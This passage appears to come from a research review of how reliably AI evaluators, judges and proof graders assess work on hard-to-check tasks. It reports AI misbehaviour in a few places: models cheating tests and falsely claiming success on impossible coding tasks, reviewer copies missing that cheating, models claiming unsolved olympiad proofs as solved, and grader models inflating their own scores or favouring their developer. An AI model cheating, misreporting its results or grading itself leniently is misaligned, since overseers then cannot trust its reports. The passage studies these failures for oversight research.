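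Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. This helped, but their ratings could be surprisingly poor measures of progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite achieving less. Reviewers occasionally missed a type of cheating that their instructions named. If the same happens with trained evaluators, one that learned from honest attempts at contest problems may misjudge work that presents a failure as a success.

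Greenblatt's evidence is his own experience, supplemented by what others told him, and he gives no counts. He warns that he often uses AI for unusually hard tasks and lets it run for a long time without supervision, which makes these problems more common and more visible. He can't always tell whether the AI lacks ability or tends to mislead. The tasks that were hard to check were often also large and difficult, so his account doesn't show how much checkability contributed. He gives a 70% chance that the problems will be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, but thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are very difficult to check.

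Bowkis and colleagues cite two results for a more extreme case, coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they can't be used to judge which model is more honest. Bowkis and colleagues treat them as the limit of a trend in which such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder.

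Impossible tasks can be checked. The developers could count the false claims because they knew that no correct solution existed, so a model could appear to succeed only by cheating or lying. A model can also cheat or lie when a task is too hard for it and its reviewers can't tell. But the figures for impossible tasks don't show how often this happens, or whether an evaluator would notice.

### A judge that could not see the result

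Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested the same AI judge on two tasks, one where it could see whether the work had succeeded and one where it could not. In the second task, an AI agent edited a small website in six rounds to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator hidden from both the agent and the judge calculated the number of sign-ups from four features, such as page size and the number of steps in the sign-up process. The judge, a stronger model than the agent, saw the website's files, each proposed change and its own earlier verdicts, and decided whether to keep the change.

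Over three runs the judge considered 18 changes. The rates that Park and Choi report correspond to it accepting 5 of the 8 real improvements and 4 of the 10 changes that brought no improvement. This is weak evidence that the judge could tell them apart, because someone who accepted 9 of the 18 changes at random would pick at least 5 of the improvements about a third of the time.

In the other task, the website had to meet five listed requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge had the list, accepted every change that helped meet the requirements, and rejected the rest.

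The contrast is clear, but it comes from a preliminary draft about one agent model, with three runs for each arrangement. Park and Choi also widened their definition of a wrongly accepted change after writing down their hypotheses. Under the original definition, which counted only changes with exactly no effect, the judge made no such errors on the sign-up task either, because all four changes counted as errors under the wider definition reduced sign-ups. In an earlier version of the experiment, when the judge saw shortened inputs, 17% of the changes it accepted on the task with listed requirements were unproductive.

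The judge's errors on the sign-up task are also weak evidence about difficult reasoning. In one case it approved a more attractive opening section that made the page heavier, and sign-ups fell by 23. The files didn't show how strongly the simulator penalised heavy pages, so a human expert could not have known this either. The judge lacked a fact about the outcome, as someone judging a new diet would, whereas a good enough solver can work out the answer to a hard MATH problem from the question alone.

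Even the simulator was an imperfect standard. When the agent removed a step in which users confirmed their email addresses, sign-ups rose. The judge rejected the change because it would admit unverified users, and a real business might agree with that decision. Park and Choi recorded the rejection as an error because the simulator counted only sign-ups.

### Three convenient properties of benchmark data

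Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks have three properties that real uncheckable tasks may lack. For each property, they built datasets without it and tested evaluators on them.

- **No feature is more salient than truth.** A feature is salient if a model picks it up easily. The team took GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, and paired a right and a wrong solution to each problem. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Other versions added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. The team also used political statements and online comments in which two features competed.
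- **Right and wrong examples are balanced.** The team varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from 0% to 100%. They did something similar with a collection of safe and harmful computer commands.
- **Every question has an answer.** The team mixed GSM8K solutions with statements of liberal or conservative values. A good evaluator should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics.

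Most of the evaluators were linear probes, a type of small classifier that Hase and colleagues also used. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning first. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would find a general sign of truth.

Other methods used no labels. Contrast-consistent search gives the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and looks for a pattern in the internal state that assigns confident and opposite scores to the two versions. Truth fits this description, because a claim and its denial can't both be true, but so does any other feature with two opposite values, such as whether the character in the prompt agrees. A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the pattern that varies most across the pairs.

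The team also tried prompting. In one version, the model labelled some examples, used its own labels as examples for the next round, and repeated the process. Finally, they tested two possible improvements, combining unlabelled data with easy labelled data and pooling the scores of 128 or 256 probes.

### No method was reliable

The character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the opinion had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model. The character was designed to be right only half the time, so a method gained nothing by following its opinion.

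The team asked whether each political statement was factually correct. Except for pooled probes from principal component analysis, every method without true labels for the task gave verdicts that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. When the team asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the verdicts of almost every method without true labels matched the comments' toxicity at least about as closely as their explicitness. The prompt named the right feature in both tasks, but most methods still tracked the more salient one.

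Training on an unbalanced mix of correct and wrong solutions had mixed effects. Contrast-consistent search subtracts the average "Yes" state and the average "No" state from the data so that the probe doesn't just learn to tell the two words apart. If every training solution is wrong, "Yes" is always the false answer, so the subtraction should also remove much of the signal for truth. Yet on GSM8K, probes trained only on wrong solutions did about as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as the team had expected.

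For the computer commands, the team measured how often an evaluator scores a random safe example above a random harmful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect evaluator scores 1. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with the 70b model but only 0.67 with the 8b model. The imbalance could not affect this probe because the probe learned only from the number statements. In their summary of the paper, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team adds that unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length.

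All the methods were overconfident about the political values. Some scored above 0.8 on the mathematics by the same measure, but for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the spread in the evaluator's scores. For an ideal evaluator, that share would be near 100%, because it would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. The prompting method that learned from its own labels ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct. Some unsupervised methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics.

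Pooling probes and combining the two kinds of data sometimes helped, but neither worked across all three problems. The scores may also overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Such a probe separates claims into two opposite groups but doesn't identify which group is true. The team chose whichever labeling scored better, which would be impossible on a task with no known answers.

### What the results mean for difficulty splits

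These results do not show that Sun and colleagues' evaluators would fail in the same way. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, such as reward models trained on thousands of solutions. Comparing two numbers is also much further from a word problem than level 3 of MATH is from level 4. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing word problems with political statements is unrealistic, and that other remedies, such as rebalancing the training data with rough labels, might help.

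The results show features that a difficulty rating leaves out. Every MATH problem has a definite answer, so an evaluator can do well on levels 4 and 5 without having to recognise a question that has none. Sun and colleagues tested how well their evaluators judged single solutions using equal numbers of right and wrong ones, but in some real uses, such as detecting sabotage, nearly all the examples may be harmless. MATH solutions also lack the political and social cues that misled the probes.

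Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because their datasets had known answers. They warn that on a real task without known answers, a method could fail without anyone noticing until serious harm occurred, and that real tasks may differ from benchmarks in ways nobody has thought to test. Passing all three of their tests would still only show that a method works on checkable tasks, though these tasks are closer to uncheckable ones than another tier of contest problems would be.

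### Human opinion as a salient feature

Burns and colleagues worry that future models may readily copy human mistakes, because what people believe may be more salient to a model than what is true. They call this problem imitation saliency. Nothing in particular would have taught the large model in their weak-to-strong experiments to predict its small teacher's mistakes, but a future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will have learned a great deal about the mistakes people make. If people train it on labels that contain those mistakes, predicting the human label may be easier than working out the right one.

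An advantage of the easy-to-hard approach is that reliable labels on easy items don't teach the model those mistakes. But such labels do little to stop an evaluator from learning to predict human opinion, as the one trained on grandmasters' grades did in the chess example. If people are right about 998 of 1,000 easy items and every label is true, an evaluator that predicts human opinion would disagree with only two labels, so training would have very little to correct.

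Whether an evaluator learns to predict the truth or human opinion may then depend on which is more salient to it. In the GSM8K experiment, for example, the character's opinion was wrong half the time but still lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points, even though schoolchildren can check the word problems.

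## How solutions change in style as problems get harder

An evaluator judges a question and a solution together, and either one can be unfamiliar. Solutions to harder questions tend to be different in style, because the questions take longer to solve and because people give them to stronger models, which may write differently. Difficulty ratings, such as the levels in MATH, describe only the questions.

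### Six features of style

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, use an example that asks for the largest of five different numbers whose pairwise sums are 101 through 109, and 111. One way to solve it is to add the ten sums, which total 1,056. Each number appears in four of them, so the five numbers total 264. The two smallest make 101 and the two largest make 111, which leaves 52 for the middle number. The second-largest sum, 109, must be the middle number plus the largest, so the largest is 57.

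According to Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to analyse and calculate, while a 72b model from Alibaba's Qwen family tended to set up equations. A 1.5b Qwen model listed possibilities in a few short steps and got the answer wrong. Solutions to a single question can differ in several ways:

- Length is the number of words or steps.
- Step size is the amount of reasoning in each step.
- Techniques are the methods used, such as solving equations or listing cases.
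- Backtracking is how often a solution returns to an earlier step, corrects it or drops an approach.
- Notation is the choice of symbols and layout.
- A solution also leaves some deductions unsaid, and the reader has to supply them.

"The total is 264, so the middle number is 52 and the largest is 57" uses the same technique as the longer solution above, but it takes one large step and omits most of the reasoning. A program can count words and steps, but judging the other features usually requires a reader who understands the mathematics.

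The chance that an evaluator meets a particular question and solution has two factors:

P(question, solution) = P(question) × P(solution | question)

Using harder questions changes the first factor, while replacing the generator or training it further changes the second, even if the questions stay the same.

### One writer for every level

The MATH split changes the questions but keeps the style of the solutions nearly fixed. In each training set Sun and colleagues used, a single model wrote the solutions for every level. The generators learned to imitate that model on levels 1 to 3, then wrote the candidate solutions for levels 4 and 5. The evaluators learned from the same model's solutions and from samples the team's own models wrote. Even when the team paired a 7b model with a 34b one, both had learned from the same solutions.

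A step in a level 5 solution would therefore have looked much like a step in a level 2 solution. Using the same writer at every level is a sensible way to study difficulty alone, but it means an evaluator could do well on the hard levels without facing an unfamiliar style.

Style changed during reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues show two answers to a question about the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before training with PPO, the generator wrote a paragraph of full sentences. Afterwards it wrote a series of short lines, most of them starting with "So". Both answers were 6, which is the area in square feet (the right answer is 864). The team calls the shift big and thinks it could explain why PPO worked so well on PRM800K. An evaluator that supplies the rewards in such a run has to judge solutions that become less like the ones it learned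 from. A ranking test on the original generator's solutions doesn't measure how well it does this.

### How length multiplies small errors

Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its errors are independent. A correct solution with n steps then has a 0.98ⁿ probability of receiving no flags, which is 82% for 10 steps and 13% for 100. To leave 82% of correct 100-step solutions unflagged, the evaluator could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of correct steps.

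The damage from a false flag depends on how researchers combine the step scores. Product scoring multiplies them, and minimum scoring takes the lowest. Suppose a correct step normally scores 0.99 and a wrongly flagged one scores 0.20.

| Correct solution | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no false flag | 82% | 13% |
| Minimum score, no flag | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Minimum score, one flag | 0.20 | 0.20 |
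| Product score, no flag | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Product score, one flag | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With minimum scoring, length doesn't lower a correct solution's score until the first false flag, which reduces it to the score of a wrong solution. At 100 steps, 87% of correct solutions get at least one false flag. Product scoring can still distinguish a long solution with one flag from one with three, but it lowers the score of every long solution. A 10-step solution with an error that the evaluator misses would score 0.90, higher than a flawless 100-step solution at 0.37.

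This bias matters little if a question's candidate solutions are all about the same length, which is likely when they come from one generator. Sun and colleagues compared seven ways of combining step scores and found that the product generally worked well for weighted voting and the minimum for best-of-n. Those choices might not suit a mixture of short and long solutions. Averaging the scores would remove the penalty for length, but it would also hide mistakes, since the average of one score of 0.20 and 99 scores of 0.99 is still 0.98.

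The assumption that the evaluator's errors are independent may be too pessimistic. If an evaluator flags every step in 2% of correct solutions and no steps in the rest, 98% of correct solutions pass without a flag, however long they are. But the 2% might be the solutions written in an unfamiliar notation, and a stronger generator might use that notation all the time.

### Harder questions and a dozen writers

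*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether evaluators can find the first wrong step in a solution or tell that it has no errors. Its 3,400 solutions were written by twelve open models for problems from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of mostly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, and the team kept a solution only if three experts agreed.

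The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of an evaluator's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on fully correct solutions. An evaluator that finds 53.1% of the errors and passes 95.3% of the correct solutions scores 68.2. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower accuracy, so an evaluator that approves every solution scores 0.

The table includes a later process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose scores come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025). The last two rows show critics, general language models that write a review of a solution before judging it.

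| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every evaluator did worse on the olympiad problems than on GSM8K and MATH, and longer solutions explain only part of the drop. Skywork-PRM-7B passed 82.9% of the fully correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If its errors were independent, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of correct steps. At that rate it would have passed about 73% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps, but it passed only 31.9%. The team had used GSM8K to choose the cut-off between right and wrong steps,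 but even the best cut-off for OlympiadBench raised the figure only to 48.1%, so the evaluator must have misjudged individual steps more often on the olympiad problems.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which the team trained on the human step labels in PRM800K, was much steadier on correct solutions. The same calculation predicts that it would pass 92% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, and it passed 87.3%. Its decline came mostly from missed errors, as it found the first wrong step in 53.1% of the faulty GSM8K solutions but only 29.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones.

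Zheng and colleagues think the labeling method hurt the weaker evaluators' performance. Automatic labels like Math-Shepherd's are based on how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step, so they depend on which model continues the solution. A correct step in a style that this model can't continue would be labeled as wrong. Counting right answers also becomes less reliable as problems get harder. In GSM8K, 3.5% of the solutions with a right final answer contained an error, compared with 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

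The results don't show how much of the decline is due to style. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the questions became harder, the solutions became longer, and the mix of generators changed because the team left out weaker models on the olympiad problems. The benchmark also evens out one feature of style, the size of the steps. Some generators wrote many tiny steps and others a few long paragraphs, so the team had one Qwen model divide all the solutions into steps of similar size.

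### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps

Zhu and colleagues tried to handle the two kinds of change separately. They call an unfamiliar question "question OOD" and an unfamiliar way of solving it "step OOD", where OOD stands for out of distribution, or unlike the training data. Before judging a step, their evaluator, RetrievalPRM, finds the questions most similar to the new one and adds them, with their labelled solutions, to its input. It then searches the solutions to similar questions for steps like the one it has to judge. The search starts with questions because similar steps can mean different things in different problems. For example, p may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

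The team trained versions with and without each kind of search and tested them on ProcessBench. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Material retrieved | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

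Similar questions helped the evaluator more than similar steps on average, but similar steps helped more on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Once the evaluator had similar questions, adding similar steps made almost no difference except on Omni-MATH, where it added 2.9 points. This fits the idea that the steps become less familiar as problems get harder.

It is weak evidence about style, though. Retrieved questions come with full solutions, so they also supply examples of steps, and the search for similar steps relies on similar questions. All the retrieved material comes from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, so it can't include a style missing from both. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure compares the meaning of the text, and that two problems can read alike but need different mathematics.

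A cleaner test would keep the questions fixed and change only the model that writes the solutions. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports a result of roughly this kind. An evaluator trained on a weaker model's solutions gave smaller gains when it judged another generator's work. The paper suggests that the evaluator may have learned only the weaker model's behaviour, and so may give low scores to steps from which that model would have failed. But an evaluator trained this way could still improve the choice among a much stronger generator's answers, so part of its skill carried over.

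### Thinking traces

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long trace of their thinking, then a short, orderly response based on it. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that, unlike the responses, the traces backtrack, and their neighbouring steps often don't connect because the model leaves an idea unresolved or repeats itself.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the percentage error in the energy stored by two capacitors. The trace starts with the wrong formula for capacitors in series, then replaces it. It calculates the uncertainty in the combined capacitance as about 4.33 picofarads, then tries a second method, which gives 6 picofarads. The final response contains only the second method and its result, an error of 1.3%.

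An evaluator trained on orderly solutions may not reliably score a calculation that the solver starts and then abandons. Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores would lower a solution's total for a mistake even if a later step corrects it. Yet a good reasoner who checks their work will make more such corrections than one who does not.

Zou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large process reward model, on 1,000 problems that both DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model had answered. Its scores for the two models' thinking traces overlapped heavily, while its scores for their final responses separated more clearly. Because the problems were the same, this comparison isolates style better than ProcessBench does. But it measures how well the scores distinguish the two models, which is only indirect evidence of how well they distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

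A second experiment measured usefulness. Each evaluator picked the best 1,000 of 59,000 traces, and the team fine-tuned a 14B model on each selection. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| How the team chose the 1,000 examples | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 67.8% | 33.3% |
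| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring traces | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring responses | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| Human selection | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8% | 47.5% |

Scoring responses instead of traces improved the results, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that style was the problem. But the improvement was four problems on MATH500 and three on GPQA-Diamond, which could easily be chance. Their own evaluator, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, has a much clearer advantage. It was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and exposure to that style may have helped, but so may the team's changes to how it defined the rewards and its use of GPT-4o to judge the steps.

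### Solutions from the strongest models of 2025

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used stronger models to write the solutions. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. The team then tested 29 evaluators. The next table compares F1 scores for finding the first error on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify.

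| Evaluator | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (critic) | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (critic) | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The number of steps can't explain such large falls, because these solutions average 9.3 steps, about the same as those in OlympiadBench. The weaker critics failed because they approved nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's results imply that, when it judged every step, it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Skywork-PRM-7B made the opposite mistake on OlympiadBench, rejecting most of the correct solutions. A developer therefore can't correct for unfamiliar solutions by making every evaluator stricter or every evaluator more lenient.

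ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 28.7 on Hard2Verify, below the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. It had been trained on one new style, the thinking traces of DeepSeek-R1, but this evidently did not prepare it for exam-style solutions by stronger models.

Style is again only one of several differences, because most of the problems ask for an open-ended answer such as a proof, and the experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The writer's effect is easier to see by comparing the three generators' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. Familiarity with a style may make an evaluator accept more steps without judging them more accurately. The comparison is not exact, because the generators got different steps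 right.

### Evaluators that reason before they judge

Most process reward models score a step immediately after reading it, whereas a critic can write out its reasoning first. It could restate an unfamiliar argument in familiar terms, test a claim on an example, or fill in steps the solution omits. An evaluator that can do this may not need to have seen the solution's style before.

The results for o1-mini on ProcessBench support this view. It had the highest score on every set and lost only 10.8 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH. But reasoning in writing did not always prevent a decline. QwQ-32B-Preview, which also reasons at length, lost 26.7 points, slightly more than the process reward model trained on PRM800K. It accepted 95.3% of the correct solutions in GSM8K but only 54.6% of those in OlympiadBench.

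Models like o1-mini may also judge better because they are better at mathematics. Pandit and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations by varying how much the same evaluator reasoned. gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 74.6 for judging single steps at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 61.5 at its lowest. A smaller version's score rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller model brought no meaningful gain, so the benefit came from longer reasoning.

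The extra reasoning may have helped the evaluator to solve the problem itself and compare the results, so this doesn't show that it helped with style in particular. Pandit and colleagues note that the critics' ranking roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that judging may require some ability to solve them. An evaluator that depends on solving the problem would cope with many styles, but would be of little use on problems it can't solve.

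They also offer a reason for optimism. When each of the three generators judged its own solutions, the share of steps it judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had written correctly. But the two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, so doing better than that takes only a modest ability to find errors.

The best evaluators in the test had closed much of the gap. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first error, and 75.7 when it labelled every step and the team took the first one marked wrong. gpt-oss-120B scored 64.8 by the second method. No process reward model scored above 37.3. All of these evaluators date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

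### Styles that no one has written in

The tests described here also leave out some of the solutions that are hardest to read. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected for ProcessBench because no three of the five experts agreed on a verdict, and they acknowledge that some of these may have been too hard for the annotators. Pandit and colleagues asked their generators for solutions laid out like a contestant's, and removed those with a few long, dense steps. Both decisions made the labels more reliable but kept the solutions closer to what people are used to reading.

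A future system might write in a style that no person or earlier model has used. It could invent notation, or skip steps that only a model with its training could readily fill in. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers does little to keep a generator's reasoning readable, and the cube example shows that a generator's writing style can change a good deal in a single training run.

An evaluator that reasons in writing might translate such a solution into ordinary steps and check those. It could repair a gap without detecting it, and then approve a sound argument that isn't in the original. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need people who can read the original well enough to label its errors.

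## How the form of the answer changes the judging

Uncheckable tasks may also differ from contest problems in what the solver has to produce. Scoring on a MATH split only checks whether a short final answer matches the stored one. An engineer's explanation of why a bridge failed can't be scored this way, so a judge has to assess the explanation itself.

### What a matched answer covers

Final-answer matching is very reliable, even when a correct answer can be written in too many ways for simple rules to recognize. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-Bench, three tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one of which has 400 problems with short answers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each answer with the key, so it can accept "all real numbers except −4" where the key has (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). It disagreed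 with human graders on nine of 800 answers.

Most olympiad geometry problems require a proof, so the team had to reword some of them to give them a final answer. In one original problem, the solver must prove that a certain angle is 45°. In the new version, the points are renamed and the solver must find a third of the angle, which is 15. Someone could do this by drawing the figure accurately and measuring, but measuring wouldn't help with the original, which already gives the angle and requires a proof.

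Uncheckable tasks usually ask for something closer to the original problem.

| Output | What a judge has to decide |
|---|---|
| Short answer | Whether it equals the stored answer |
| Proof | Whether every step follows and the steps together establish the claim |
| Design | Whether it would work at an acceptable cost |
| Diagnosis | Whether it explains the symptoms better than the alternatives do |
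| Research conclusion | Whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim |

### Right answers with wrong arguments

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. With outcome labels, the first solution would count as correct and the second as incorrect, although the reasoning is equally bad in both. An evaluator trained on such labels learns to predict whether the answer is right, not whether the argument is sound.

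Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, of which 60 reach the right answer, but 12 of those 60 contain bad arguments. The table compares an evaluator that identifies right answers perfectly with one that identifies good arguments perfectly.

| Solutions | Number | Tracks answers | Tracks arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound argument | 48 | accepts | accepts |
| Right answer, bad argument | 12 | accepts | rejects |
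| Wrong answer | 40 | rejects | rejects |
| **Accuracy by the answer key** | | 100% | 88% |
| **Accepted solutions that are sound** | | 80% | 100% |

The better judge of arguments scores lower against the answer key. But if each evaluator only has to pick one solution per problem, both can score 100%, and then their scores on the split don't show which one judges arguments better.

The ProcessBench results described earlier suggest that the problem gets worse as questions get harder. At the error rate for its hardest olympiad set (51.8%), about 31 of the 60 right answers would have bad arguments, so only 48% of the solutions the answer-tracking evaluator accepts would be sound.

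Real evaluators don't score solutions strictly by their final answers, which can be an advantage. The outcome model trained by Sun and colleagues, for example, seems to have learned to recognise sound steps. A stronger evaluator could solve the problem itself and compare answers, so it may learn less about arguments from the same labels.

### Proofs by models that had learned from answers

In early 2025, the leading models did about as well as top human contestants on the AIME, where each answer is a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested such models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which the AIME is a qualifier. The USAMO has six proof problems, each worth seven points. Eleven models made four attempts at each problem, and two experts graded every solution.

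The best model averaged 12.6 of 42 points, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 or less. Those seven wrote 168 solutions between them, and only one got full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success.

Some of the errors looked like habits from training on final answers. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and claimed that it always held, which often works when only the final answer is graded. They also put answers in boxes when the problem didn't call for it. One model, QwQ, correctly found that every even number satisfied the conditions of problem 5, but then boxed 2 as its answer.

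The low scores don't isolate the effect of the format, because USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems. The scores are also out of date. Luong and colleagues report that Grok 4 Heavy later scored 76.2% on the same contest and an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0%. The contest was public by then, and on 18 newly written problems Grok 4 Heavy scored only 11.1% and Gemini Deep Think 61.1%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports 98% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 contest, so leading models can now write olympiad proofs, though someone still has to judge them.

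IMO-Bench shows the format's effect more clearly because it tests answers and proofs separately. The table gives selected models' scores on the 400 short-answer problems and on two sets of 30 proof problems, with experts grading the proofs.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
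| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The three tests use different problems, so GPT-5's drop from 65.6% to 20.0% could be due to differences in difficulty. Comparing models is more informative. DeepSeek R1 and o3 scored nearly the same on short answers, but o3 scored almost twice as high on the basic proofs. o4-mini beat GPT-5 on short answers but did much worse on proofs. A model's score on final answers was therefore an unreliable guide to how good its proofs were, even compared with other models' proofs.

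Proof scores are less certain than answer scores. Petrov's team gave o3 an average of 9.1 points on the 2025 USAMO, while its score in IMO-Bench corresponds to 22 points. For the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, the scores were 12.6 and 0. The models' attempts may have differed in quality or the graders in strictness, whereas in a short-answer contest only the attempts could differ.

### How well automated graders judge proofs

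Petrov and colleagues also had three language models grade the proofs using a correct solution and a marking scheme. Two of the three greatly inflated the scores. One of them, o3-mini, gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. The third model, o4-mini, was closer to the experts overall but favoured models from OpenAI, its own developer.

Newer graders are better, though how much better depends on what they have to decide. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested five models as judges on proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the part of IMO-Bench that contains 1,000 human-graded proofs. Each model was given a correct solution, and a proof passed if it earned at least six of seven points. On a sample of 200 proofs, the models agreed with the human verdict 80% to 88% of the time. Humans had failed 71.5%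 of the sample, so a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with them 71.5% of the time.

Grayzel also checked all 1,000 proofs with three cheap models and passed a proof only if all three accepted it. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, set a harder test by planting subtle errors, such as applying a lemma without justification, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Two experts graded the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time.

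The team measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. In the main comparison of 14 models, every model stayed below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. On average, this help raised agreement by only 0.06, partly because some small models couldn't follow the correct solution and did worse with it.

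A correct solution serves as a long answer key that the grader can compare the proof with. An evaluator on an uncheckable task has no such solution, so the 0.53 is more relevant for such tasks than the higher figures. A known solution can also mislead a grader. Luong and colleagues found that their automated grader sometimes missed errors in the overall logic or was too harsh on correct but unconventional proofs.

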